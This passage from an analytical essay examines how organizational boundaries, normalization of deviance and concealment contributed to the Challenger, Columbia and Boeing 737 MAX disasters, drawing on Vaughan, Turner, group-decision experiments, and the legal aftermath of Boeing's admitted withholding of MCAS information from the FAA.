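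Investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and said the Ethiopian final report omitted evidence it had supplied. The NTSB also called a finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reports the NTSB's further complaint that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. French investigators made similar criticisms.

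The case against MCAS depends little on why the sensor failed, because an airliner has to survive an ordinary bird strike on one sensor's vane.

The dispute about the pilots is more substantial. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots knew more than the Lion Air crew had, and they might have survived if they had fully trimmed the aircraft electrically before using the cutout switches. But Boeing had rated the hazard as major on the assumption that crews would do this promptly and correctly. The NTSB itself had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of so many simultaneous alerts.

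## How do organizational boundaries hide danger from competent people?

Most people in these three cases were good at their jobs, and most passed on the information their procedures required. Diane Vaughan, who spent about nine years studying NASA's decision to launch Challenger, used the idea of structural secrecy to explain how a serious danger can stay hidden in organizations like these.

### What Vaughan means by structural secrecy

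In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan defined structural secrecy as the way "the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations impedes knowledge and understanding" of what people do at work. It doesn't require anyone to hide anything. A large organization splits its work among units, often in different cities, that mostly can't see what the others are doing. Each unit has its own technical language, which outsiders may misread. Senior people are too far from the work to observe it, so they rely on briefings.

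More communication doesn't necessarily help. If every office receives every report, people get more than they can read, so they rely on summaries, which leave things out. NASA meant the Flight Readiness Review to overcome this by having outsiders challenge each team's analysis. According to Vaughan, the outsiders did so aggressively, but they depended on the team for data and could question only what the team presented.

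Vaughan defines structural secrecy slightly differently in *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares the two shuttle accidents, as something that hides how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion and the foam. That is too strong, since the head of the astronauts' office had apparently never heard of the seal problem, but it is useful to distinguish knowing about a problem from knowing how serious it is. An executive who has sat through five briefings on O-ring erosion may think he understands it and be less likely to ask questions than someone who has just heard of it.

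Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she chose to study Challenger because managers seemed to have broken safety rules to stay on schedule. About halfway through a year of reading testimony, she realized that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. She relied first on documents from before the accident and interviewed people later, because she thought hindsight would distort their memories. This makes her account more trustworthy than one built on interviews alone. But her 1998 statement that "no rule violations occurred" goes too far, given the unreported launch constraint.

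### How a known problem becomes normal

Structural secrecy may explain why outsiders didn't step in, but not why the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters, and had the data in front of them, kept recommending launch. Vaughan attributes their recommendations to the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" here means that the hardware behaves in a way its designers did not expect, even though the people involved may be following every rule.

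A shuttle team finds unexpected damage, studies it, and decides that flying is safe as long as the damage stays within some limit. The shuttle comes back, which seems to confirm the decision. When the next flight produces slightly worse damage, the team compares it with the damage from the last flight instead of with the original design.

In Vaughan's account, the warning signs also looked less alarming at the time than they do now. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. Once erosion became frequent, engineers took it as evidence that the boosters were working as predicted.

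Pressure to keep flying made this easier. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by flying often. NASA's engineers had to meet the technical standards of the Apollo program while keeping to a budget, a schedule and a growing body of procedures. Vaughan calls this combination of demands the culture of production. NASA stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for long investigations of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Engineers who had followed every procedure also felt sure they had done all they could.

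The theory fits both shuttle accidents well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board endorsed it, but Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter of its report that sets out these organizational causes. The endorsement is therefore weaker support than it seems. The theory fits the 737 MAX poorly because MCAS had no long record of minor failures for Boeing to get used to. Its first known false activation came the evening before the Lion Air crash.

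### Telling structural secrecy from other explanations

Outsiders can confuse several other explanations with structural secrecy. One is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. The table gives one test for each explanation.

| Explanation | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural secrecy | The people who need information don't get it, or get too little to judge it | Would they have acted differently if they had seen the whole file? |
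| Deliberate secrecy | Someone decides to keep others from finding out | Did anyone do something mainly in order to conceal the problem? |
| Fear of speaking | People see a danger but keep quiet to protect themselves | Would they have spoken up if they could have done it anonymously? |
| Groupthink | Members of a group hide their doubts from each other | Would they have decided differently by secret ballot? |
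| Normalization of deviance | People have the evidence but have learned to accept it | Would the same file alarm a competent newcomer? |

The case of NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, is a plausible example of structural secrecy. He said he would have insisted on a new joint if he had known the backup seal was unreliable, though people tend to say such things after a disaster. Linda Ham's case looks more like normalization, because she had seen the tank project's argument about foam and thought it was lousy, yet she accepted its conclusion about Columbia.

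Thiokol's private discussion on January 27 resembles groupthink in some ways, but the engineers argued openly with their managers and lost. A secret ballot among the four managers might have shown whether Robert Lund still opposed the launch when he changed his vote.

These tests are hard to apply because most of them depend on what people would have done in other circumstances. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, an anonymous channel might have helped Rodney Rocha, who never sent his angry e-mail about Columbia, but the chain of command also kept the managers from hearing his team's case.

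### Barry Turner's disasters that incubate

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied scattered information a decade before Challenger. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found that trouble had built up unnoticed before each one. He expanded the idea in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*.

In Turner's account, an organization starts with beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misunderstand them. Eventually some incident sets off the disaster and exposes the gap in the precautions. After the rescue work, an inquiry helps people revise their beliefs.

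People can miss these events because they dismiss complaints from outsiders, fail to follow outdated rules, or are reluctant to fear the worst. They may also concentrate on a "decoy", a problem that distracts them from a bigger one, as the worry about Columbia's tires arguably did.

Turner was especially interested in situations where "a number of parties handling a problem" cannot all get the same information (quoted in Howd, 2018, *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*). The retrospective *Barry Turner* also quotes his remark that organizations achieve some coordination by getting decision-makers to "neglect the same kinds of consideration", a problem that sharing information would not solve. Boeing and the FAA shared such a blind spot about how fast pilots react, so they might well have met without questioning the four-second assumption.

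Vaughan acknowledged that her findings confirmed Turner's. In a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, she added an explanation of why information ends up where it does, pointing to competition, the organization's structure and its relations with regulators. She also showed that a disaster can incubate in plain view, as it did when NASA discussed the O-ring erosion in formal reviews and accepted it.

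### Five ways a boundary can hide a danger

Dividing a system into parts makes it easy to assign responsibility for each part, but much harder to assign it for how the parts affect each other. The orbiter project could treat the 1983 foam strike as resolved by repairing the tiles, because it was responsible for the tiles but not the foam. The number of possible interfaces also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among 10 parts to 4,950 among 100. In most pairs, the parts have no important effect on each other, but someone has to work out which ones do.

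Reports also get shorter as they go up, as the O-ring analysis did when it shrank from 18 pages to one in February 1985. If people at each of three steps keep a fifth of what they receive, less than 1 percent reaches the top. Some shortening is unavoidable, but people tend to cut questions they think they have already answered. If an answer is wrong, nobody higher up will see the question. A safer summary would include the best reason to disagree with it, even if that meant leaving out some supporting data.

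Labels like "acceptable risk" save people from repeating an analysis, but they omit the conditions that made the conclusion reasonable. Boeing kept its "major" rating for MCAS after making the software more powerful, and someone who saw only that word couldn't tell that the rating depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. If the label had included that condition, a specialist in pilot behavior might have objected.

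Rank and job titles affect whose knowledge people hear. According to Vaughan, some participants in the Challenger teleconference had information that might have changed the outcome but didn't mention it. Some deferred to authority, while others thought they hadn't worked on the boosters recently enough to comment. Most of Thiokol's engineers expected more O-ring damage but not a catastrophe. The one engineer who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call because he was following NASA's norms about who could speak. Thiokol's engineers also didn't know that people at the other two sites expected NASA to stop the launch.

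Deferring to specialists is usually sensible, but it works less well when the question is new. Nobody on the call had launched a shuttle at such a low temperature, so job titles were a poor guide to who had something useful to say. Still, the call might not have gone any better if all 34 people had given opinions about rubber.

Contracts and relocations can separate the people who use a method from those who know its weaknesses. This happened when the Crater work moved from California to Houston just before Columbia's last flight. A new team can quickly get the formula and the manual, but it may take years to learn when not to trust them.

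Vaughan describes a similar loss across NASA. During Apollo, NASA did most of its technical work itself, so even senior staff stayed close to the hardware. For the shuttle, it relied much more on contractors, and many of its engineers became supervisors who had a lot of paperwork and had to judge work they no longer did themselves. Contracting out doesn't always lead to worse advice, though. Thiokol was a contractor, and its engineers gave NASA the right advice on January 27.

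### Groups that hold all the clues

So far the evidence has come from disasters, which makes it hard to know how much these mechanisms matter. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, complained that accident investigators examine systems that failed but not similar ones that haven't. Vaughan says the conditions behind structural secrecy are common to all organizations, and most organizations never have a disaster on this scale. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can compare groups that differ only in how they received information.

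In a "hidden profile" experiment, a group has enough information between them to find the best option, but no member has enough alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Of the 16 facts about each candidate, eight were favorable for Candidate A and four each for B and C.

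In some groups, every student received all the facts. In the others, each student received only some, but the four students together had them all. The table shows one way the researchers divided the information about A and B.

| Facts about the candidate | A: whole group | A: each student | B: whole group | B: each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
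| Negative | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

B looked clearly better than A to each student. The researchers had warned everyone that the others might have different information. They collected the written descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with only seven of the 38 groups with divided information, or 18 percent. Each of those seven had at least two members who had favored him from the start. Discussion didn't help the groups with divided information, since about 23 percent of their members preferred A beforehand and about 19 percent afterwards.

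Stasser and Titus explained this partly by chance. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. If n people know it, the chance that it comes up is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning it, the group has a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact known to one person and a 76 percent chance of hearing a fact known to four. All four students knew B's good points, but only one knew each of A's unshared good points. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) notes that other researchers have suggested group members have too much to remember.

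The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information made better decisions.

Disagreement may help too. Stasser and Titus found that groups did no better when their members started with conflicting preferences, though they had expected an improvement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), however, groups with dissenting members made better decisions, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still if a dissenter already favored the right answer.

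These experiments show that people can fail to combine what they know even when they have no reason to hide anything. They don't show how often this happens at work, because the researchers chose the facts so that each person's share would be misleading. The groups were small, and most of the studies used undergraduates, as *Quality of group decisions by board members* points out. Engineers often have weeks to investigate and can check documents.

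They also work on problems that may have a provable answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook less when they believe such an answer exists. Thiokol's engineers may not have had this advantage on January 27, since they thought they lacked the data to prove their case.

### Do people who design connected parts talk to each other?

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, an idea that became known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, an organization assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five stages and the second in three.

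If Conway was right, two groups that seldom talk are likely to produce parts that fit together badly. But he was generalizing from examples, and a product can also shape the organization, as when a company organizes its teams around an existing product.

In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described "architectural innovation", in which a company connects familiar parts in a new way. Established firms often miss the importance of such changes because they have built their knowledge of the old connections into their routines and departments, so people no longer think about them. Henderson and Clark's evidence came mainly from one industry, the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and they were explaining lost business, not accidents. Still, MCAS fits the description well, because Boeing connected an existing sensor to an existing tail in a new way.

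*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) directly compares the technical connections between a product's components with the conversations between the teams designing them. The product was the PW4098, a large jet engine made by Pratt & Whitney. The company divided the engine into 54 components in eight systems, with one team for each component. Six more teams were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

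The researchers first asked experts which components depended on each other, for instance because one passed heat or vibration to another. They then asked the teams who they had gone to for technical information. The table compares the two sets of answers for the 54 component teams. It counts each direction separately, since one component can depend on another without the reverse being true.

| Interface according to the experts | Teams talked | Teams did not talk |
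|---|---|---|
| Strong | 180 | 70 |
| Weak | 169 | 150 |
| None | 74 | 2,219 |

The teams did not discuss 220 of the 569 known interfaces, or 39 percent. They missed 28 percent of the strong interfaces and 47 percent of the weak ones. They also missed 52 percent of the interfaces between different systems, where the researchers found no evidence that teams covered strong interfaces better than weak ones. Engineers later told the researchers that they had mistaken many of the strong interfaces for weak ones.

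Most of the missed weak interfaces only slightly reduced the engine's performance or durability. But two missed strong interfaces caused major setbacks. One led to overloaded parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign them and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, which nobody discovered until the first engines were in service, when the problem cost far more to fix.

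Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a requirements document that teams regularly updated together. In two cases, teams followed the document and saw no need to meet. Sosa and colleagues report that meeting would have revealed loads passing between the teams' parts that the document did not mention. Some of the 74 conversations without a known interface uncovered connections that the experts had missed. Managers later set up dedicated teams to handle some of these connections in the next engine.

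The 39 percent figure probably overstates how much the teams missed. Some of them got information through a third team, and the comparison left out the six integration teams, which talked to almost everyone. The study also covered only one engine at one company, and the researchers did not claim the results would apply elsewhere.

*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* took a similar approach at a large car company, using warranty repairs to measure quality. Parts of the car tended to have more problems where engineers communicated less than the technical connections seemed to require. Field studies like these are rare because researchers need both a map of the product and a record of who talked to whom. Testing whether the same gaps predict fatal accidents would be even harder, since few companies have had enough fatal accidents to compare.

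## Did nobody understand the danger, or did some people know?

Explaining these disasters by fragmented understanding places little blame on anyone, because people can fail to combine what they know without behaving badly. But two Thiokol employees accused managers of overriding a clear warning about Challenger, and US prosecutors charged Boeing with a crime over the 737 MAX.

### Did Challenger's managers gamble?

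Robert Lund already had Roger Boisjoly's 1985 memo about the possible loss of a crew when he and three other managers reversed Thiokol's advice. The people making the decision changed during the half-hour break, but the engineers' evidence did not. Allan McDonald refused to sign the new recommendation, so Joe Kilminster signed it in Utah. Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz then telephoned their superior and did not mention the O-rings. This looks like the behavior of people who knew the risk and took it.

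Boisjoly thought so. In lectures to engineers after the accident, he called the decision unethical and blamed NASA for intimidating its contractor. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen, also describes an attempted cover-up. At a closed hearing about two weeks after the accident, McDonald thought NASA's witness was glossing over the teleconference, so he stood up uninvited and told the commissioners that Thiokol had advised against launching. But playing down the argument afterwards is weak evidence of what an official believed the night before the launch, because he may simply have feared blame for the seven deaths.

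Boisjoly also sued Thiokol for defrauding the government. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the suit in 1988, treating the launch recommendation as an engineering judgment, which can be wrong without being a lie.

Diane Vaughan had already written a book on corporate crime, and she told Davies that the people who taught her about the booster joints included Boisjoly and Leon Ray, an early critic of the design at Marshall. She nevertheless came to reject the theory of "amoral calculation", in which managers knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. In her view, the managers still sincerely believed on January 27 that the joints were an acceptable risk. Malcolm Gladwell brought this conclusion to a wide audience in his essay *Blowup* (1996).

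A rough calculation supports her. A White House advisory committee later put the cost of recovering from the accident at $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Suppose that postponing the launch by a day would have cost $1 million. A manager who cared only about money should then have launched only if he thought the chance of disaster was below:

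$1 million ÷ $12 billion = 1 in 12,000

Statisticians later estimated a 13 percent chance that launching Challenger would end in disaster, which put the expected loss at about $1.6 billion. With management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss was $120,000. Even a manager who considered only money would have waited if he had believed the engineers, so the decision to launch suggests that the managers didn't believe them.

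One weakness of the calculation is that the person deciding doesn't pay the $12 billion. A manager who delays a launch takes the criticism himself, whereas a disaster is unlikely and its losses fall mostly on others. Mulloy also worried that a temperature limit might hold up launches until April, not just for one day. Still, a manager whose booster destroyed a shuttle would probably damage his own career.

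Charles Perrow made a different objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He argued that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did not treat the danger as normal. They recommended against launching, and their managers overruled them. Perrow's argument is hard to dispute for that evening, but it explains less about the previous four years, when many of the same engineers had agreed that the shuttle could keep flying.

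Some of Vaughan's readers also overstate structural secrecy. The Field Guide's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book compiled from secondary sources, says the organization's structure kept anyone from putting all the information together, but Thiokol's engineers had put together enough to recommend a delay.

A manager can do wrong without believing that a disaster is likely. Thiokol's four managers discounted the judgment of the people who knew the joint best because they relied on a backup seal they had little reason to trust. Reinartz kept the dispute from his superior. These actions were at least careless, and some would call them reckless. But no document or testimony shows that any of these men expected the joint to fail.

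### Was schedule pressure the real cause?

All three programs were under schedule pressure. Before Challenger, NASA was trying to fly more often than it could manage, and the Presidential Commission found that this had reduced the time for crew training and left the program short of spare parts.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004. The station had run far over budget, and NASA needed to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial and the pressure to meet it intense. The shuttle program had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade, while NASA contracted out more of the work, including some safety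 oversight.

The deadline probably mattered more in October 2002 than during Columbia's flight. Recording the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly could have delayed the next launch. Managers assigned an "action" instead, which kept the schedule intact. Photographing Columbia's wing in January 2003 would have taken some time away from experiments and perhaps caused a little embarrassment. Linda Ham was worried about the next mission's schedule, but her belief that foam was harmless is enough to explain why she didn't pursue the pictures.

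Between Challenger and Columbia, NASA grounded the shuttle fleet three times for a month or more because of technical problems. Managers were evidently willing to stop flying for a hazard they took seriously, so pressure to meet the deadline cannot by itself explain why they didn't take foam seriously.

Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that it had designed the MAX in response to a rival's new aircraft, which the agreement does not name.

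Part of the MAX's appeal was that pilots of the older 737 would need little training. The FAA grades such training from Level A to Level E. A pilot can do Level B on a tablet in a few hours, but Level D generally requires time in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars and takes pilots away from paying passengers. One of Boeing's stated design objectives was for the FAA to require no more than Level B. In November 2014 one Boeing pilot wrote to another that nothing could jeopardize Level B. A month later the second pilot wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would say he had cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

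These messages date from more than a year before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. After that change, anyone who told the FAA's training evaluators about it would be putting that money at risk. Telling them would have taken one phone call, but the financial pressure gave people at Boeing a reason not to.

At Thiokol, by contrast, pressure was a cause in its own right. The managers had already heard the engineers' case in person, so NASA's displeasure affected what they did with information they already had.

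### What Boeing admitted

When it signed the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted a detailed statement of facts about two of its technical pilots, whose job was to give the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group everything it needed to decide on pilot training. According to that statement:

1. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the group that MCAS could activate only in fast, tightening turns. This was still the design.
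2. Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range. It told FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, but not the training group.
3. On August 16, 2016, the training group provisionally chose Level B, assuming no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.
4. On November 15, 2016, the senior pilot noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them.
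5. A senior engineer confirmed the wider range to the senior pilot at around the same time.
6. A week later the senior pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, on the grounds that it was outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017.
7. The FAA published the report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS.

Until November 15, understanding inside Boeing was fragmented, because the engineers had changed the software and the pilots who briefed the FAA didn't know. Boeing admits that after that date the two pilots deliberately withheld what they had learned, and that the junior pilot misled the FAA again after the Lion Air crash by denying that he had known.

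The FAA's airworthiness and training groups had separate staff and reporting lines, which made the concealment easier. A routine conversation between them might have exposed the discrepancy. However, it is unclear how much the airworthiness staff knew, because Boeing's certification plans did not describe the low-speed function.

Boeing's admission concerns only the speeds at which MCAS worked and the training pilots needed, which is narrower than many accounts of the scandal suggest. The statement of facts does not cover the reliance on one sensor or the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, and it does not show that either Boeing pilot expected a crash. Prosecutors also wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

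### Did the concealment cause the crashes?

The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) summarized the crashes as the result of pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That would make the concealment central. This explanation fits the Lion Air crash fairly well, because the crew had never heard of the software pushing the nose down, but it fits the Ethiopian Airlines crash less well, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then.

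If the two pilots had spoken up in November 2016, the FAA might have required simulator training and a description of MCAS in the manuals. It might also have asked more questions about the design, but redesigning the software was outside the training group's job. Their honesty would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances, but MCAS would still have relied on a single sensor.

### The acquittal, the rejected plea and the dismissal

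Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot until 2018, was the only person prosecutors charged. The 2021 agreement does not name the senior pilot, but the description matches Forkner's job. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. An update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* dates the verdict to March 23, 2022.

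The verdict and Boeing's admission are legally compatible, because the jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved specific charges against one man, who had no part in the company's agreement. But as evidence of what happened, they support different conclusions. Boeing signed its statement to avoid a trial, and the statement blamed only two employees, one of whom had already left, so the company had little reason to defend them.

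Judge Reed O'Connor, who presided over Forkner's trial and Boeing's case, did not think the acquittal helped Boeing. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that Forkner's defense had blamed a wider failure of corporate culture, and that the charge against Boeing concerned that same culture. His account is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' view in 2021 that the problem was confined to a few people.

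The 2021 agreement would have let Boeing avoid conviction if it complied with the terms for three years. The announced total was $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines, including payments Boeing had already made. Another $500 million went to the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing was estimated to have saved by avoiding simulator training.

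In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. Prosecutors then dropped the demand for a plea. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted the facts and that they amounted to a crime. It agreed to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The new agreement required a consultant chosen by Boeing instead of an independent monitor.

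The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that prosecutors defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor called this claim "unserious", given that Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He thought the agreement failed to protect the flying public, but he dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, because under precedent he could not substitute his judgment for the prosecutors'.

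Some families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 supported the deal. The appeals court ruled against the challengers on March 31, 2026, holding that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had turned them away in 2023 for coming too early. The court refused to rehear the case in May, and its ruling took formal effect on June 18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

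As of late 2026, Boeing has not been convicted in this case and faces no pending charge. The appeals court held that prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, which runs until at least the end of May 2027.

At a civil trial in August 2026 over the death of Mick Ryan, a United Nations worker on the Ethiopian flight, Boeing accepted full responsibility for the crash, as Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. The jury awarded his family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Boeing's admission does not establish which employees knew what. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024), from his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, and other relatives, had offered facts beyond the 55 that Boeing and prosecutors had agreed on.

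| Claim | Source of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two technical pilots hid MCAS's wider speed range from the training group | Prosecutors | Boeing admitted it in 2021 and 2025 |
| Forkner committed wire fraud | Prosecutors | A jury acquitted him |
| Further facts beyond the agreed 55 | Victims' families | Allegations that no criminal trial has tested |
| Boeing is responsible for the Ethiopian crash | Victims' families | Boeing accepted this in a civil trial |

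### How hindsight changes the evidence

A warning is easy to recognize once it has come true. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and mostly didn't realize that knowing it had influenced them.

Experts judging their own profession do something similar. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anesthesiologists reviewed cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed temporary harm to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

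Accident investigators face a stronger version of this problem, because everyone knows the crew died. Investigators also tend to remember the warnings that were right. Few people recall Rockwell's worry about ice before Challenger's launch, or the fear of flat tires during Columbia's flight. A manager who stopped for every warning might never have launched a shuttle.

This defense is stronger for Columbia's managers than for Challenger's. Columbia's engineers had reported no threat to the flight, whereas Thiokol formally recommended against launching and gave a specific reason. A manager could see without hindsight that Thiokol's objection was not a routine worry. The 1985 O-ring memos are harder to judge fairly without knowing how many equally alarming memos about other parts turned out to be wrong.

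### What comparison would show that fragmentation raises risk?

Investigators found divided knowledge in all three cases, but they would probably find it in most large projects that end well. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 engineering projects have fragmented understanding, and that ten of the 1,000 end in disaster:

| | Disasters | Safe projects | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 9 | 891 | 1% |
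| Not fragmented | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Someone who studied only the disasters in this example would find fragmentation in nine out of ten and might well blame it, even though it makes no difference to the risk. The shuttle program flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and Columbia's last launch, with much the same division of labor throughout.

A convincing study would measure fragmentation before anyone knew how the projects turned out. Researchers could map the technical interfaces in each project, check whether someone was responsible for each one, and then follow the projects for years. They would also have to compare projects of similar difficulty, because a harder project can be both more fragmented and more dangerous without the fragmentation causing the danger.

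Disasters are too rare for such a study to be practical. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the disaster rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group. If they counted serious design errors instead, and fragmentation raised the rate from 10 percent to 20 percent, they would need about 200 in each group. The jet-engine and car studies used milder outcomes of this kind, but a factor that predicts warranty repairs may not predict crashes.

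It would be easier to compare decisions within one organization. Researchers could collect every serious anomaly on the shuttle, have people assess them without knowing the outcomes, and check whether NASA handled anomalies worse when they crossed from one project to another. NASA badly handled both the foam problem, which crossed projects, and the O-ring problem, which stayed mostly within the booster project.

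### Where each party belongs

The table sorts the main parties into the four situations that can look alike after a disaster: nobody knew of the danger, nobody put together what different people knew, people didn't heed a warning, or someone knew and hid it. Several parties fit more than one.

| Party | Situation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger** | | |
| Thiokol's engineers | Warning unheeded | They advised against launching below 53°F, and their managers reversed the advice |
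| Thiokol's managers, Mulloy and Reinartz | Warning unheeded; a knowing gamble is unproven | They heard the engineers' case and trusted the seals anyway |
| George Hardy and others listening at Marshall | Pieces not combined | They did not know that the engineers still objected after the break |
| Aldrich and Moore | Warning unheeded, because it never reached them | Both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections |
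| Ice inspection team | Pieces not combined | They measured very cold boosters but did not know about the O-ring dispute |
| **Columbia** | | |
| Tank project and Integration Office | Pieces not combined | In 1992 they closed the same foam loss with contradictory labels |
| RCC specialists | Nobody knew | NASA did not test large foam pieces against the panels until after the accident |
| Debris Assessment Team | Nobody knew; request unheeded | They found no safety-of-flight issue but wanted pictures, which they never got |
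| Ham and the Mission Management Team | Pieces not combined; nobody knew | They never heard the team's case for pictures, and believed foam was harmless |
| **737 MAX** | | |
| Boeing's MCAS engineers and safety analysts | Pieces not combined | They extended MCAS without updating the safety assessment or testing all the alarms together |
| Boeing's two technical pilots | Pieces not combined until November 15, 2016; then knew and hid it | Boeing's admission, which covers the speed range and not the danger of a crash; a jury acquitted Forkner |
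| FAA training group | Pieces not combined, partly because Boeing hid one | Other FAA staff had heard about the wider speed range |
| Lion Air's crews and mechanics | Pieces not combined | The previous captain's remedy did not reach the crew that crashed |

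## Have reforms restored a view of the whole system?

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger and removed the foam ramps whose debris had hit Columbia. Boeing rewrote MCAS. These repairs fixed known faults, but it is much harder to tell whether the same organizations would now notice a different danger that spans several of their departments. Two failures in 2024 give some indication. A 737 MAX lost part of its fuselage wall in January, and Boeing's Starliner spacecraft lost thrusters with two astronauts aboard in June.

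### Independent engineers at NASA

After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office at NASA Headquarters with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA opened the office but did not give it that authority, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later pointed out. Safety staff at the human space flight centers still worked for their center's director. NASA also moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to Washington to avoid repeating the communication failures that preceded Challenger. In 1996 it moved control back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who was running the program from Washington, thought the move back would restore the structure that had failed, and he left the agency for several years.

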